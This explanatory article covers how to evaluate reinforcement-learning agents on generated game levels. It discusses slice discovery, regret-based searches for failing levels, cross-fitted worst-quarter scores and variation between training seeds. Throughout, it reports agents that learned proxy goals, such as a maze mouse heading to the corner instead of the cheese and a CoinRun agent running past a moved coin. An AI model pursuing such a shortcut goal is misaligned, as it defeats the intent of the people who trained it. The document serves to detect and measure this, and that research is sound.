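This is the Elo formula, used to rate chess players. It works only if an agent's choices are roughly consistent. If an agent usually chose red crosses over blue rings, blue rings over black diamonds, and black diamonds over red crosses, no set of scores could match its choices. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the rest, the scores were 89.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

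The stronger influence of shape on these agents seems to contradict the earlier preference for the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute their result to their use of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, which are known to tend to classify objects by shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so the network type can't fully explain the difference. The images and objects also differed. Brown and Young drew each object 16 pixels wide, whereas the line in the original experiment could vanish altogether. They also trained agents only on red, blue and black goals, so no goal was bright in two channels as yellow is.

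The agent's preference also depends on which shape and colour it trained on. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. Neither colour nor shape therefore explains the preferences of all these agents. Brown and Young also used only one training seed for each agent, and the experiments with yellow lines showed that the seed alone can change such a preference. Their averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than the results for any single agent.

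### Strata without sharp edges

The radiologists labelled each X-ray as showing a drain or not, and two scores were enough to reveal the gap. The maze results are harder to split into two groups. Grietzer and Turner describe the effect of distance as fairly smooth, with no threshold beyond which the mouse stops going for the cheese. An evaluator who labelled mazes "near" and "far" would have to choose a boundary, and mazes just on either side would have almost the same success rate. A graph of success against distance, or a map like the one for the 122 cheese positions, needs no boundary.

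Evaluators also have to consider features together. Cheese far from the corner may still attract the mouse if it is only a few steps from the decision square, so breaking results down by one distance at a time would mix mazes in which the mouse behaves differently. Evaluators could instead use the formula to sort mazes by predicted probability of success and report results for each band. But the formula was fitted to one agent, and a new agent may need different coefficients or features.

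Brown and Young measured how badly different descriptions of an agent matched its choices, which gives a rough idea of how far features can be treated separately. The mismatch was 0.368 when every outcome was assumed to be equally likely, 0.125 when each colour and each shape had its own score and the two were added, and 0.092 when each of the 24 objects had its own score. Adding colour and shape scores therefore achieved about 88% of the improvement that came from scoring every object separately. Some of the remainder may come from particular combinations, such as a red cross being more attractive than its colour and shape would suggest. But part of it may be noise, because a description with 24 scores per agent will always fit at least as well as one with ten.

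X-rays also have graded features, such as the size of a pneumothorax. The binary label for drains was convenient partly because one of the most important features, the drain, happened to be either present or absent.

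## How can strata be found when nobody has labelled the levels?

In the maze experiments, the researchers watched recordings of the mouse, guessed that distance mattered and then measured it. An evaluator with an unfamiliar game needs a more systematic way to form such guesses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods on X-rays: labelling strata in advance, auditing errors and clustering. All three also work on agents in some form. Generated games allow a fourth method, in which a program keeps building levels until it finds some where the agent does badly.

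### Recording features beside each seed

To label levels in advance, an evaluator makes a table with one row per level. Each row records the seed and the quantities the generator used, such as the coin's position and the number of enemies. It also records features that a second program computes, such as the length of the shortest path to the coin. The evaluator then runs the agent, adds a column for how each episode ended, and compares success across the values of each feature.

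Without such a table, researchers have little to vary. Kirk and colleagues argue that when a game takes only a seed, the only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. Choosing test seeds more cleverly doesn't help, since any random sample only estimates the average over all levels. They recommend games that combine procedural generation with control over the levels. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify part of a level in a description language and let the generator fill in the rest.

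The table can expose any weak stratum that depends on a listed feature, if the test includes enough levels of that kind. It can't show the effect of a feature that nobody listed or that never varies. In ordinary CoinRun, for example, a column for the coin's distance from the end of the level would hold almost the same value in every row.

That constant is itself a useful warning, and an evaluator can spot it before running any agent. The same is true of missing combinations. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, some training levels vary friction while gravity stays at 1, and the others vary gravity while friction stays at 1. A table of settings would make it obvious that the agent never meets low friction and low gravity together. But many features stay fixed in any game, as Shah and colleagues pointed out, and the table doesn't show which of them hides a shortcut.

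### Watching the failures

To audit an agent's errors, an evaluator sorts the failed episodes by outcome and watches some from each group, along with some successful episodes for comparison.

*Understanding RL Vision* describes an audit of this kind on a CoinRun agent that had trained for about two billion steps and failed on roughly one level in 200. The researchers examined a few failures step by step, using a display of which objects in the image raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success, and could usually work out what had happened. In one episode, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The agent had no memory, so it couldn't allow for a hazard that had just gone out of view. Unlucky choices also often contributed, because the agent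 chose its actions partly at random.

The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples, so the examples don't show how common each cause was. In a separate count over 10,000 levels, the agent failed on 0.37% by hitting a buzzsaw, 0.16% by hitting an enemy moving left, 0.12% by hitting an enemy moving right, and 0.08% for other or multiple reasons.

They then edited the network to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Buzzsaw failures rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the other categories hardly changed. Blinding the agent to left-moving enemies raised failures caused by those enemies to 4.69% and failures caused by right-moving enemies to 0.97%, which makes sense because enemies can turn around. Sorting failures by the object the agent hit therefore separated different skills.

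Yet the audit gave no sign that the agent would ignore a moved coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues later tested this agent on levels with the coin elsewhere, and like their own agents, it ran to the end unless it happened to hit the coin. On ordinary levels, running right earns the reward, so the shortcut causes no failures to audit. The display was even somewhat misleading, since it showed coins contributing to the agent's estimate of success.

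Besides examining failed episodes, an auditor can search for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's critic had predicted. With this filter, the researchers found that the critic had once mistaken a curved shape in the background for a coin, and had once mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. The filter should also flag the moment when the agent reaches the end of a moved-coin level and the expected reward doesn't arrive. It would not flag the end of an ordinary level, where the reward arrives as expected.

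### Clustering what the network computes

Clustering needs neither a list of features nor a person who notices a pattern. *No Subclass Left Behind* introduced a method called GEORGE, which first estimates the missing subclass labels and then uses them to train a better classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the superclass labels.
2. For each image, take the numbers the network computes just before its final output, and compress them to one or two dimensions.
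3. Divide the images of each superclass into clusters.
4. Train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

If $\tilde z_i$ is the cluster of image $x_i$, $y_i$ its superclass, $n_c$ the size of cluster $c$ and $\ell$ the loss (a measure of error), the last step looks for the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,\tilde z_i=c} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

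The researchers first tried *k*-means, the method used on the chest X-rays, but it often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. Small clusters often contain the rare cases on which a classifier does worst. GEORGE therefore sets the number of clusters automatically, splits the clusters further to find small ones, and discards splits that look spurious.

Across four image collections, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst true subclass by 22% on average. Training with the real subclass labels reduced it by 51%, so the estimated labels gave less than half of the possible benefit. They were more useful for measuring accuracy on the worst subclass. Accuracy on the worst cluster differed from it by, on average, less than half as much as overall accuracy did.

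To apply the first three steps to an agent, an evaluator could record the network's activity during each episode, cluster the episodes and compare success rates. But one reason to expect this to work on images doesn't carry over to agents. *No Subclass Left Behind* argues that if two subclasses have identical features in the network, the network's outputs for them must be identical too. Since both subclasses share the same correct answer, accuracy must also be equal. Any gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ to some degree.

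An agent's reward depends on the level as well as the agent's actions. Two CoinRun levels could produce the same features in the agent and the same run to the right, even if only one has a coin in the way. Trinh and colleagues suspected that the CoinRun agent's internal representation doesn't contain the coin at all. If so, clustering that representation can't separate levels by the coin's position, even though success depends on it. The chest drain was easier to find because the classifier apparently used it, so the classifier's features had to reflect the drain. In CoinRun, the evaluator needs to find the object the agent ignores. Clustering recorded properties of the levels, or images processed by a separate network, would avoid this problem.

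### How slice discovery explained a gap between men and women

GEORGE is one of many slice discovery methods. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes how these methods usually work: they represent each case as a list of numbers, often compress the list, cluster the cases, and rank the clusters by performance. Olesen, Weng and colleagues applied their own method to chest X-rays, where earlier studies had found that classifiers performed differently on men and women. The gap persisted even when the training data included equal numbers of each.

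For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed chest drains. The paper reports this difference in the opposite direction from what a drain shortcut should produce, though this may be a wording error. A clearer result was that the network's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible, in both sexes and both collections, whether or not the patient had the condition.

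In one of the collections, CheXpert, drains appeared in about half of pneumothorax cases for both sexes. Among patients without pneumothorax, they appeared in 23.0% of men's images and 14.7% of women's. A network that relies on drains should therefore give more false alarms for men. To test this explanation, the researchers also measured AUC on a test set where drains were equally common in men and women. The gap between the sexes was significant on the natural mix of images ($p<0.001$) but not on the balanced set ($p>0.1$).

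A non-significant gap may still be real, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. Even so, balancing the suspected feature gives much better evidence than finding it in a cluster, because balancing tests whether the feature accounts for the gap. Likewise, if an agent seems worse at large mazes, where the cheese also tends to be farther from the corner, an evaluator can compare large and small mazes with the same mix of distances.

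The same study found what may be a new shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Cables from heart monitors appeared in 99% of the labelled images in the best cluster of positive cases and 50% in the worst. Among negative cases, they appeared in 10% of the best cluster and 95% of the worst. We would expect this pattern if the network treats cables as a sign of disease. The researchers labelled only 100 images per cluster, which was enough because they knew where to look. They were not medical experts, and they did not test the cables' effect by balancing how often they appeared in positive and negative cases.

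### Are the discovered slices real?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can identify what the cases in a weak cluster have in common. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the network's errors. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the network was bad at. The researchers then gathered photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object overall.

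| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All three | 51% |

These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching photographs. Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Three students saw each group, and they all agreed on what the photographs had in common for only 25% of the groups from the two methods.

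Coherent groups were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group fitted the student's description, the description was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the methods look for errors. A method might pick out the few snowy photographs that the network got wrong and leave out the many it got right, making snow look like the problem. They advise users to check every description on new data. This is easier with games than with photographs, since an evaluator who suspects wide gaps are the problem can generate a thousand new levels with wide gaps.

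*HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field still has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth to compare against. It also warns against counting slices as separate faults, because fixing one slice improved performance on others that shared some of its features. An agent's low scores on long levels and on levels with many enemies might likewise have a single cause.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that many recent methods describe each slice using a separate language model, which has no access to how the network reached its answers. Their method works on networks that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and base the final answer on them, so it can identify the concepts behind each group of errors. They acknowledge that some slices reflect noise, and rank slices by how compact they are and how consistently the network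 gives the same wrong answer within them, with a penalty for very small slices. The penalty guards against chance patterns, but it could also lower the rank of a rare group of distinguishing levels.

### Slice discovery for policies

Only a few studies have applied these ideas to agents. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) clusters the internal states of a policy for Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car must climb a hill. Two clusters suggested situations that the policy handled badly. In one, accelerating left instead of right for a single step at the start would have raised the return from 17 to 22. In the other, accelerating right from the start would have raised it from 37 to 41. These are only two runs, but the check is sound, because the existence of a better action shows that the low return was not simply due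 to a difficult starting position.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used a model that processes images and text to explain each failed robot run, then used a language model to sort the explanations into named groups. On 100 simulated kitchen failures, the groups covered all eight categories that experts had defined. The individual explanations were less reliable. Another language model judged that they agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones, and Gupta and colleagues warn that explanations may be plausible but incorrect.

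The groups were still useful. For a robot that navigates offices, they included collisions with thin objects and with featureless walls. The researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places like these, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples uniformly reduced it only to 34%.

This method starts from failures alone, so it can't give a success rate for each group. A hundred collisions with glass doors is a high failure rate if the robot encountered 200 such doors, but a low one if it encountered 20,000. Like the CoinRun audit, the method also misses shortcuts that lead to success. Given levels where the coin has been moved, it might well produce a group called "ran past the coin", but on ordinary levels the same behaviour would count as success, so those runs would never reach the model.

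### Searching for bad levels

An evaluator with a generator can also actively search for failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a search in which a program sets the starting conditions, checks the outcome and stops at the first catastrophic failure. The simplest version draws conditions at random. A more efficient version uses records from the agent's training to choose conditions that are more likely to cause failure.

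Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched over the structure of three-dimensional mazes. Their agents matched human performance on average, but the search found simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. Other agents often failed in the same mazes, even those with quite different network designs, so the failures were not specific to one training run.

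A search for the lowest return has an obvious flaw, because nothing scores lower than a level that no agent can solve. The last step of GEORGE would have the same problem if one of the clusters consisted of unsolvable mazes, since training would concentrate on levels where no improvement is possible. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, avoids this problem:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

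On an unsolvable maze, the regret is zero because both terms are zero. The regret is large if the mouse could reach the cheese but goes to the empty corner instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a search for high-regret levels finds distinguishing levels without labels. Their simpler search draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. A more advanced search, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels.

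In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, both searches selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture, which was usually enough to change what the agents learned. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained by any of these searches went for the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, a share at which random selection had failed. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the searches had few to select, and most of the searches eventually failed. In a further experiment, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the mixture, provided that its edits could create them, so this kind of search can reach a stratum that the mixture lacks.

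The search depends on a good estimate of regret. For these small games, the researchers could write a program that calculates the best possible return exactly. This usually can't be done, so they also tried estimating regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level minus its current average. This worked less well, and in Keys and Chests it misled the search.

Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and an agent that favours keys has never opened more than one chest there. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret (its best result minus its average) is $1-1=0$, although its true regret is two chests. On an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might once have opened three chests and now average two, for an estimated regret of one. The search would keep the ordinary level and drop the distinguishing one. In the experiment, ACCEL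 with this estimate did worse than random selection, apparently because its extra flexibility made it more susceptible to the biased estimates.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a simulated robot navigation task. Two common approximations of regret did not reliably pick out levels that the agent solved only some of the time, and one of them tended to be slightly higher on levels the agent had already mastered. The paper proposes selecting levels by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so it is a sensible guide to what the agent can learn next.

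A score that is zero whenever the agent always fails would be a poor guide to shortcuts. If an agent runs past the coin every time, its success rate is $p=0$ and the level scores zero, the same as an impossible level. An evaluator looking for a firmly established proxy goal needs to keep the levels where the agent always fails and check whether success was possible.

### Difficult levels or a shortcut?

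All of these methods find levels where an agent does badly, but doing badly on many such levels is not evidence about its goal. A maze may be unsolvable or have so many turns that most agents get lost. *No Subclass Left Behind* similarly distinguishes image subclasses that are inherently hard to classify from those that a network classifies poorly because they are rare. Giving a subclass more weight in training removes only the second kind of weakness.

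Calculating the best possible return rules out unsolvable levels but not difficult ones. A path-finding program solves a long maze as easily as a short one, so an agent that gets lost in a long maze has high regret even if it is pursuing the intended goal. To separate difficulty from a shortcut, the evaluator should test a second agent on the same levels. This agent should have a similar design and amount of training, and it should have learned the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents of this kind entirely on distinguishing levels and used their returns to judge how well any agent could be expected to do.

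If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is this reference agent, the regret of the tested agent $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\underbrace{\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}};\theta)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_{\text{ref}};\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)}_{\text{gap between the agents}}$$

Suppose that a search turns up three groups of mazes on which the tested mouse does badly, with these success rates:

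| Group of mazes | Best possible | Reference agent | Tested agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unsolvable |
| Long, winding route | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Difficult |
| Short route, cheese far from the corner | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Possible shortcut |

The tested agent's regret is 0.70 in the second group and 0.80 in the third, so regret alone barely distinguishes the two groups. But the gap between the agents is 0.05 in the second group and 0.75 in the third.

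A large gap does not prove that the tested agent has a proxy goal, because the reference agent has practised on levels with the cheese in unusual places and may just be better at reaching it. The evaluator therefore also has to record whether the tested agent walked straight to the empty corner, which suggests a proxy goal, or wandered and got stuck, which suggests a capability failure. Matched levels, in which only the cheese moves, help to confirm that its position is responsible.

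Training a reference agent requires distinguishing levels, so the evaluator needs some idea of what the proxy goal might be. An evaluator without one can start with the easiest levels on which the agent fails. Ruderman and colleagues tested agents that could handle complicated mazes but failed to reach the goal in some simple ones. Difficulty is unlikely to explain such failures.

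## How many levels, episodes and training seeds does a breakdown need?

If a weak stratum makes up a share $\alpha$ of all levels, a random test of $n$ levels misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

If a type of level makes up a fraction $\alpha = 0.01$ of all levels, a random sample of 200 levels has a 13% chance of including none of that type, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance. For a 95% chance of including at least one, an evaluator needs about $3/\alpha$ levels, or 300 in this case.

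Even five levels are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With one episode on each, the measured rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If the agent succeeds on three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side takes up to 96 levels from the stratum, so an evaluator who draws levels at random needs about $100/\alpha$ in total, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of levels that belong to the stratum.

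| Stratum's share of levels | Chance that 200 levels miss it | Chance that 500 levels miss it | Random levels needed for about 100 from the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.7% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 61% | 100,000 |

Noticing a large gap takes far fewer levels than measuring it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of levels outside the stratum. If the stratum were no harder, the agent would fail two or more of five levels from it only 0.4% of the time, so two failures are a good reason to look closer. An evaluator who controls the generator can then make another hundred levels of the same kind, without drawing 10,000 at random.

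More episodes on the same levels are a poor substitute for more levels. If an evaluator runs $E$ episodes on each of $L$ levels from a stratum, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{LE}$$

where $p$ is the agent's true success rate on a level, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p$ between levels, and the bar denotes an average over levels. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. If an agent always solves half of the levels and never solves the others, ten episodes on each of ten levels give a standard error of 16 points. One episode on each of 100 levels gives five points for the same effort. Repeated episodes are useful when the evaluator wants to know about individual levels, for example to rank them.

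### Why the worst levels look worse than they are

Even without labels, an evaluator can report *worst-quarter success*, the mean success on the 25% of levels where the agent does worst. This is a form of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases.

The obvious way to calculate it is biased, because a level can land in the worst quarter through bad luck. Suppose that the agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, so that no level is worse than any other, and that each level gets four episodes. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution:

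| Successes out of 4 | Measured success | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1/16 |

The worst quarter is 4/16 of the levels. It contains the 1/16 with no successes, and the other 3/16 come from the levels with one success. Its measured score is therefore

$$\frac{\frac{1}{16}\times 0 + \frac{3}{16}\times 0.25}{\frac{4}{16}} = 0.1875$$

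or about 0.19, although the true value is 0.5. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated this case with 2,000 levels and also got 0.19.

The remedy is to choose the worst levels on one set of episodes and score them on another, because bad luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. In *cross-fitting*, the evaluator also swaps the two sets and averages the results, so that both sets are used for scoring. This gave 0.49 in the simulation, which is within sampling error of 0.5.

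Cross-fitting leaves a smaller bias in the opposite direction when levels really do differ. A few episodes can't identify the worst quarter exactly, so some better levels get in and raise the score. For example, let the true success rate be 0.2 on a quarter of the levels and 0.6 on the rest. The binomial probabilities then give these expected scores:

| Episodes used to rank each level | Scored on the same episodes | Scored on new episodes | True worst-quarter success |
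|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

In this example the true value lies between the two estimates, and both become more accurate with more episodes. Reporting only the cross-fitted score may make an agent look more reliable than it is.

The worst quarter of levels may also be too large a fraction to average over. If an agent fails every level in a 1% stratum and succeeds in 98% of episodes on every other level, its average success is 0.970 and its true worst-quarter success is 0.941. The worst-quarter figure stays high because the failing levels make up only 4% of that quarter, whereas the mean over the worst 1% would be zero.

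### Ranking methods by their worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues report success for several such fractions. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels and run the agent for ten episodes on each. They then select the given percentage of levels where that agent did worst, run it on them again and report only the new results. They repeat this for every training seed.

The protocol changed their comparison of training methods. In the simulated robot navigation task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels. But Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the researchers' own method, which selects levels by $p(1-p)$, did better than the other practical methods on the worst levels, for a wide range of fractions of levels counted as worst. In Minigrid, a maze game, most methods also performed similarly on hand-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better on the worst random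 ones. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, the methods scored about the same even on the worst levels.

The same researchers designed the training method and the test, so their results don't show that SFL produces robust agents in general. The test also scores each agent on its own worst levels, so the scores don't show whether two agents fail on the same levels.

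### Five robots and eight terrain settings

Gilewicz and colleagues adapted this kind of evaluation to simulated four-legged robots. They compared 14 ways of choosing training levels on five robots, with five training seeds for each combination, for a total of 350 training runs. A level is a patch of terrain described by eight readable numbers, such as the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps, plus a seed that fixes the random details. An episode succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

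The main test uses 2,048 random levels, reduced to a quarter of full difficulty because some robots can rarely cross the full-difficulty versions. Every trained agent runs four episodes on each level in each of two separate passes, which allows cross-fitting. A second test uses terrain that no method trained on, including regular stairs, trenches and waves.

Two methods for training the Go1 robot tied on the random levels but differed on the new terrain. DR-easy trains only on nearly flat levels, while Terrain-CL moves to steeper and rougher versions of a level as the robot succeeds.

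| Method | Random levels | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| DR-easy | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3% | 45.8% |

Across training seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points on random levels and 0.5 on the new terrain. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap of 0.7 points, but not the gap of 7.2 points.

The tie may be partly a ceiling effect. The commanded walking and turning speeds vary between episodes, and some commands lead the robot in a curve that never gets far enough from the start to succeed. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that even a Go1 that followed every command perfectly would succeed only about 70% of the time. Both methods were close to that limit on the easier levels, which left little room for a difference to show.

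To find which terrain limits each method, the researchers increased one feature at a time and kept everything else flat. They recorded the largest value at which the robot still succeeded half the time. For Go1, the limit for climbing stairs was 3.5 cm with DR-easy and 4.1 cm with Terrain-CL. For descending stairs, it was 6.1 cm and 7.7 cm, and for gaps it was 2.1 cm with both methods. These readable settings help explain a difference that the average over random levels did not show.

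Changing one feature at a time can't find a weakness that appears only when two features combine, such as gaps on a slope. The random levels vary all eight numbers together, so an evaluator could use them to find such weaknesses, but there are too few levels to split by many numbers at once. If each number is split into low, medium and high, a pair of numbers gives nine groups of about 228 levels each. All eight numbers together give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ groups, more than three times as many as there are levels.

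Worst-quarter success added less information here than in the mazes. On every robot except Spot, the methods that led on the worst quarter were also among the leaders on average. This benchmark's version of SFL, which differs somewhat from the original, did not have the best worst-quarter score on any robot.

For the W01-TEK robot, agents trained by domain randomization averaged 84.5% success on the random levels and 84.6% on the worst quarter. The levels that looked worst in one pass were no worse in the other, so there is little sign that terrain caused the failures. If the researchers had ranked and scored the levels on the same four episodes, the worst quarter would have scored about 62% even if every level had the same 84.5% success rate. An evaluator could then have spent a long time trying to explain a difference caused by chance.

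The opposite problem appears at full difficulty. Terrain-CL succeeded in 5.0% of episodes on the Barkour robot, and its cross-fitted worst-quarter score was 2.3%. With an average of 0.2 successes in four episodes per level, at least 80% of the levels had no successes. The ranking couldn't separate the worst quarter from this larger group, so 2.3% probably overstates success on the worst levels.

### Comparing two methods level by level

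To check whether two methods solve different levels, Gilewicz and colleagues pool eight episodes from each of five training seeds, so each method's success rate on a level is based on 40 episodes. They count the levels on which each method does better, then average the absolute difference between the two rates over all levels.

Some of that difference is luck, even between identical policies. The researchers therefore calculate a *noise reference*, the average absolute difference that two identical policies would show. If the two methods' measured rates on a level are $A$ and $B$, the reference assumes that both have the true rate $p = (A+B)/2$. For $n$ episodes each, the expected absolute difference is approximately

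$$\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 40$, this is about nine points. If two methods have the same average and differ by nine points on a typical level of this kind, there is no evidence that they solve different levels. A typical difference of 25 points would be well above the nine-point reference.

But even a 25-point difference could be due to chance. The reference treats the 40 episodes as independent, although each trained agent produced eight of them. Suppose that each training run produces an agent that either always or never solves a certain level, with equal probability. Each method then effectively has five results on that level instead of 40, and two batches of five runs of the *same* method would differ by about 25 points on average. A safer check would repeatedly shuffle whole training runs between the two methods and recalculate the difference.

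### Why one trained agent is not enough

Testing one agent on 10,000 levels gives a precise result for that agent, but another training run with the same settings might produce an agent with a different weakness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary accuracy would not have selected the most robust one.

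The same can happen within strata of an ordinary test set. Researchers trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more between networks than overall accuracy did. Smaller groups give noisier scores, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to measure how much random groups of the same size vary. For one skin type, with 437 images, the variation was consistent with chance ($p = 0.29$). For another, with 798 images, it looked more systematic ($p = 0.03$).

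The quadruped benchmark includes a more drastic case. On W01-TEK, the method PAIRED+BiBC averaged 70.3% on random levels, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points across its five training seeds. One failed run may explain the spread. In tests of single terrain features, the roughest ground the robots could handle averaged 8.0 cm with a standard deviation of 4.5, which is what four runs at the maximum of 10 cm and one run at zero would give. If the four successful runs were equally good on the random levels, they scored about 82% and the fifth about 23%, so no run scored close to the average.

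A standard confidence interval also works badly here. Student's $t$ method, which assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, gives a range from 38% to 103%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the *bootstrap* as a default, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and records how much the average changes. It doesn't assume a bell shape, but it generally needs more runs to give a narrow interval. With only five runs, it is better to show all five scores.

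The formula for missing a rare stratum also applies to training runs. If 10% of runs produce an agent with some shortcut, a set of five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. In the experiment with 512 maze agents, only one strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable. If that is the true frequency, an evaluator would need to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of finding another.

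An evaluator should therefore vary level seeds and training seeds separately, by testing every agent on the same levels. The results form a table with one row per level and one column per agent. If most agents fail on a level, it is probably difficult or exposes a shortcut that they share. If one agent scores low on every level, its training run went badly. If only a few agents fail on the same group of levels, they may have learned a shortcut that the rest avoided. Giving each agent its own random levels would make these patterns much harder to separate.

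Adding test levels usually takes less compute than adding training seeds. On Go1, testing an agent on 2,048 levels for eight episodes each takes at most 4.9 million steps, about 0.5% of the billion steps used to train it. An evaluator can therefore test on thousands of levels long before having enough compute for a tenth or twentieth training run.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers want a summary score that is reliable with only a few runs. Published comparisons on a benchmark of 26 Atari games mostly used three or five runs and reported the median score over games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran each of five algorithms 100 times on the same games and found that reliable medians would take more like 50 to 100 runs.

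They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. Each score is one training run's result on one game. A few extreme scores affect this average much less than an ordinary mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median.

Because the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, it can leave out a failing stratum completely. This happens when the stratum makes up less than a quarter of the scores and all its scores are the lowest. Worst-quarter success instead averages that lowest quarter.

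In the quadruped benchmark, for example, Gilewicz and colleagues combine the five robots by rescaling the scores on each so that the worst method's average becomes 0 and the best method's becomes 1. On random levels, DR-easy has an interquartile mean of 0.92, close to the highest, 0.94. But on Spot it has the lowest average of all 14 methods. Its five runs on Spot are 20% of its 25 scores and almost certainly the lowest five, so the interquartile mean discards them. The ordinary mean of its rescaled scores is about 0.77.

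In this case the omission does little harm, because the methods' average success rates on Spot differ by only 3.8 points and the rescaling exaggerates the gap. But the calculation would have given much the same result if DR-easy had failed on Spot entirely while other methods succeeded.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean to compare algorithms over many tasks, and they don't suggest using it alone. Their other recommendations include:

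- confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately for each task
- *performance profiles*, graphs of the share of runs that score above each possible value
- the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target score, which gives no credit for exceeding the target
- the *probability of improvement*, the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task
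- publishing the scores of all runs

A performance profile shows a failing group, and high scores elsewhere can't cancel it out in the optimality gap. But if each score is already an average over levels, neither summary can reveal a weak group of levels within a game, so the evaluator has to keep the results for individual levels.

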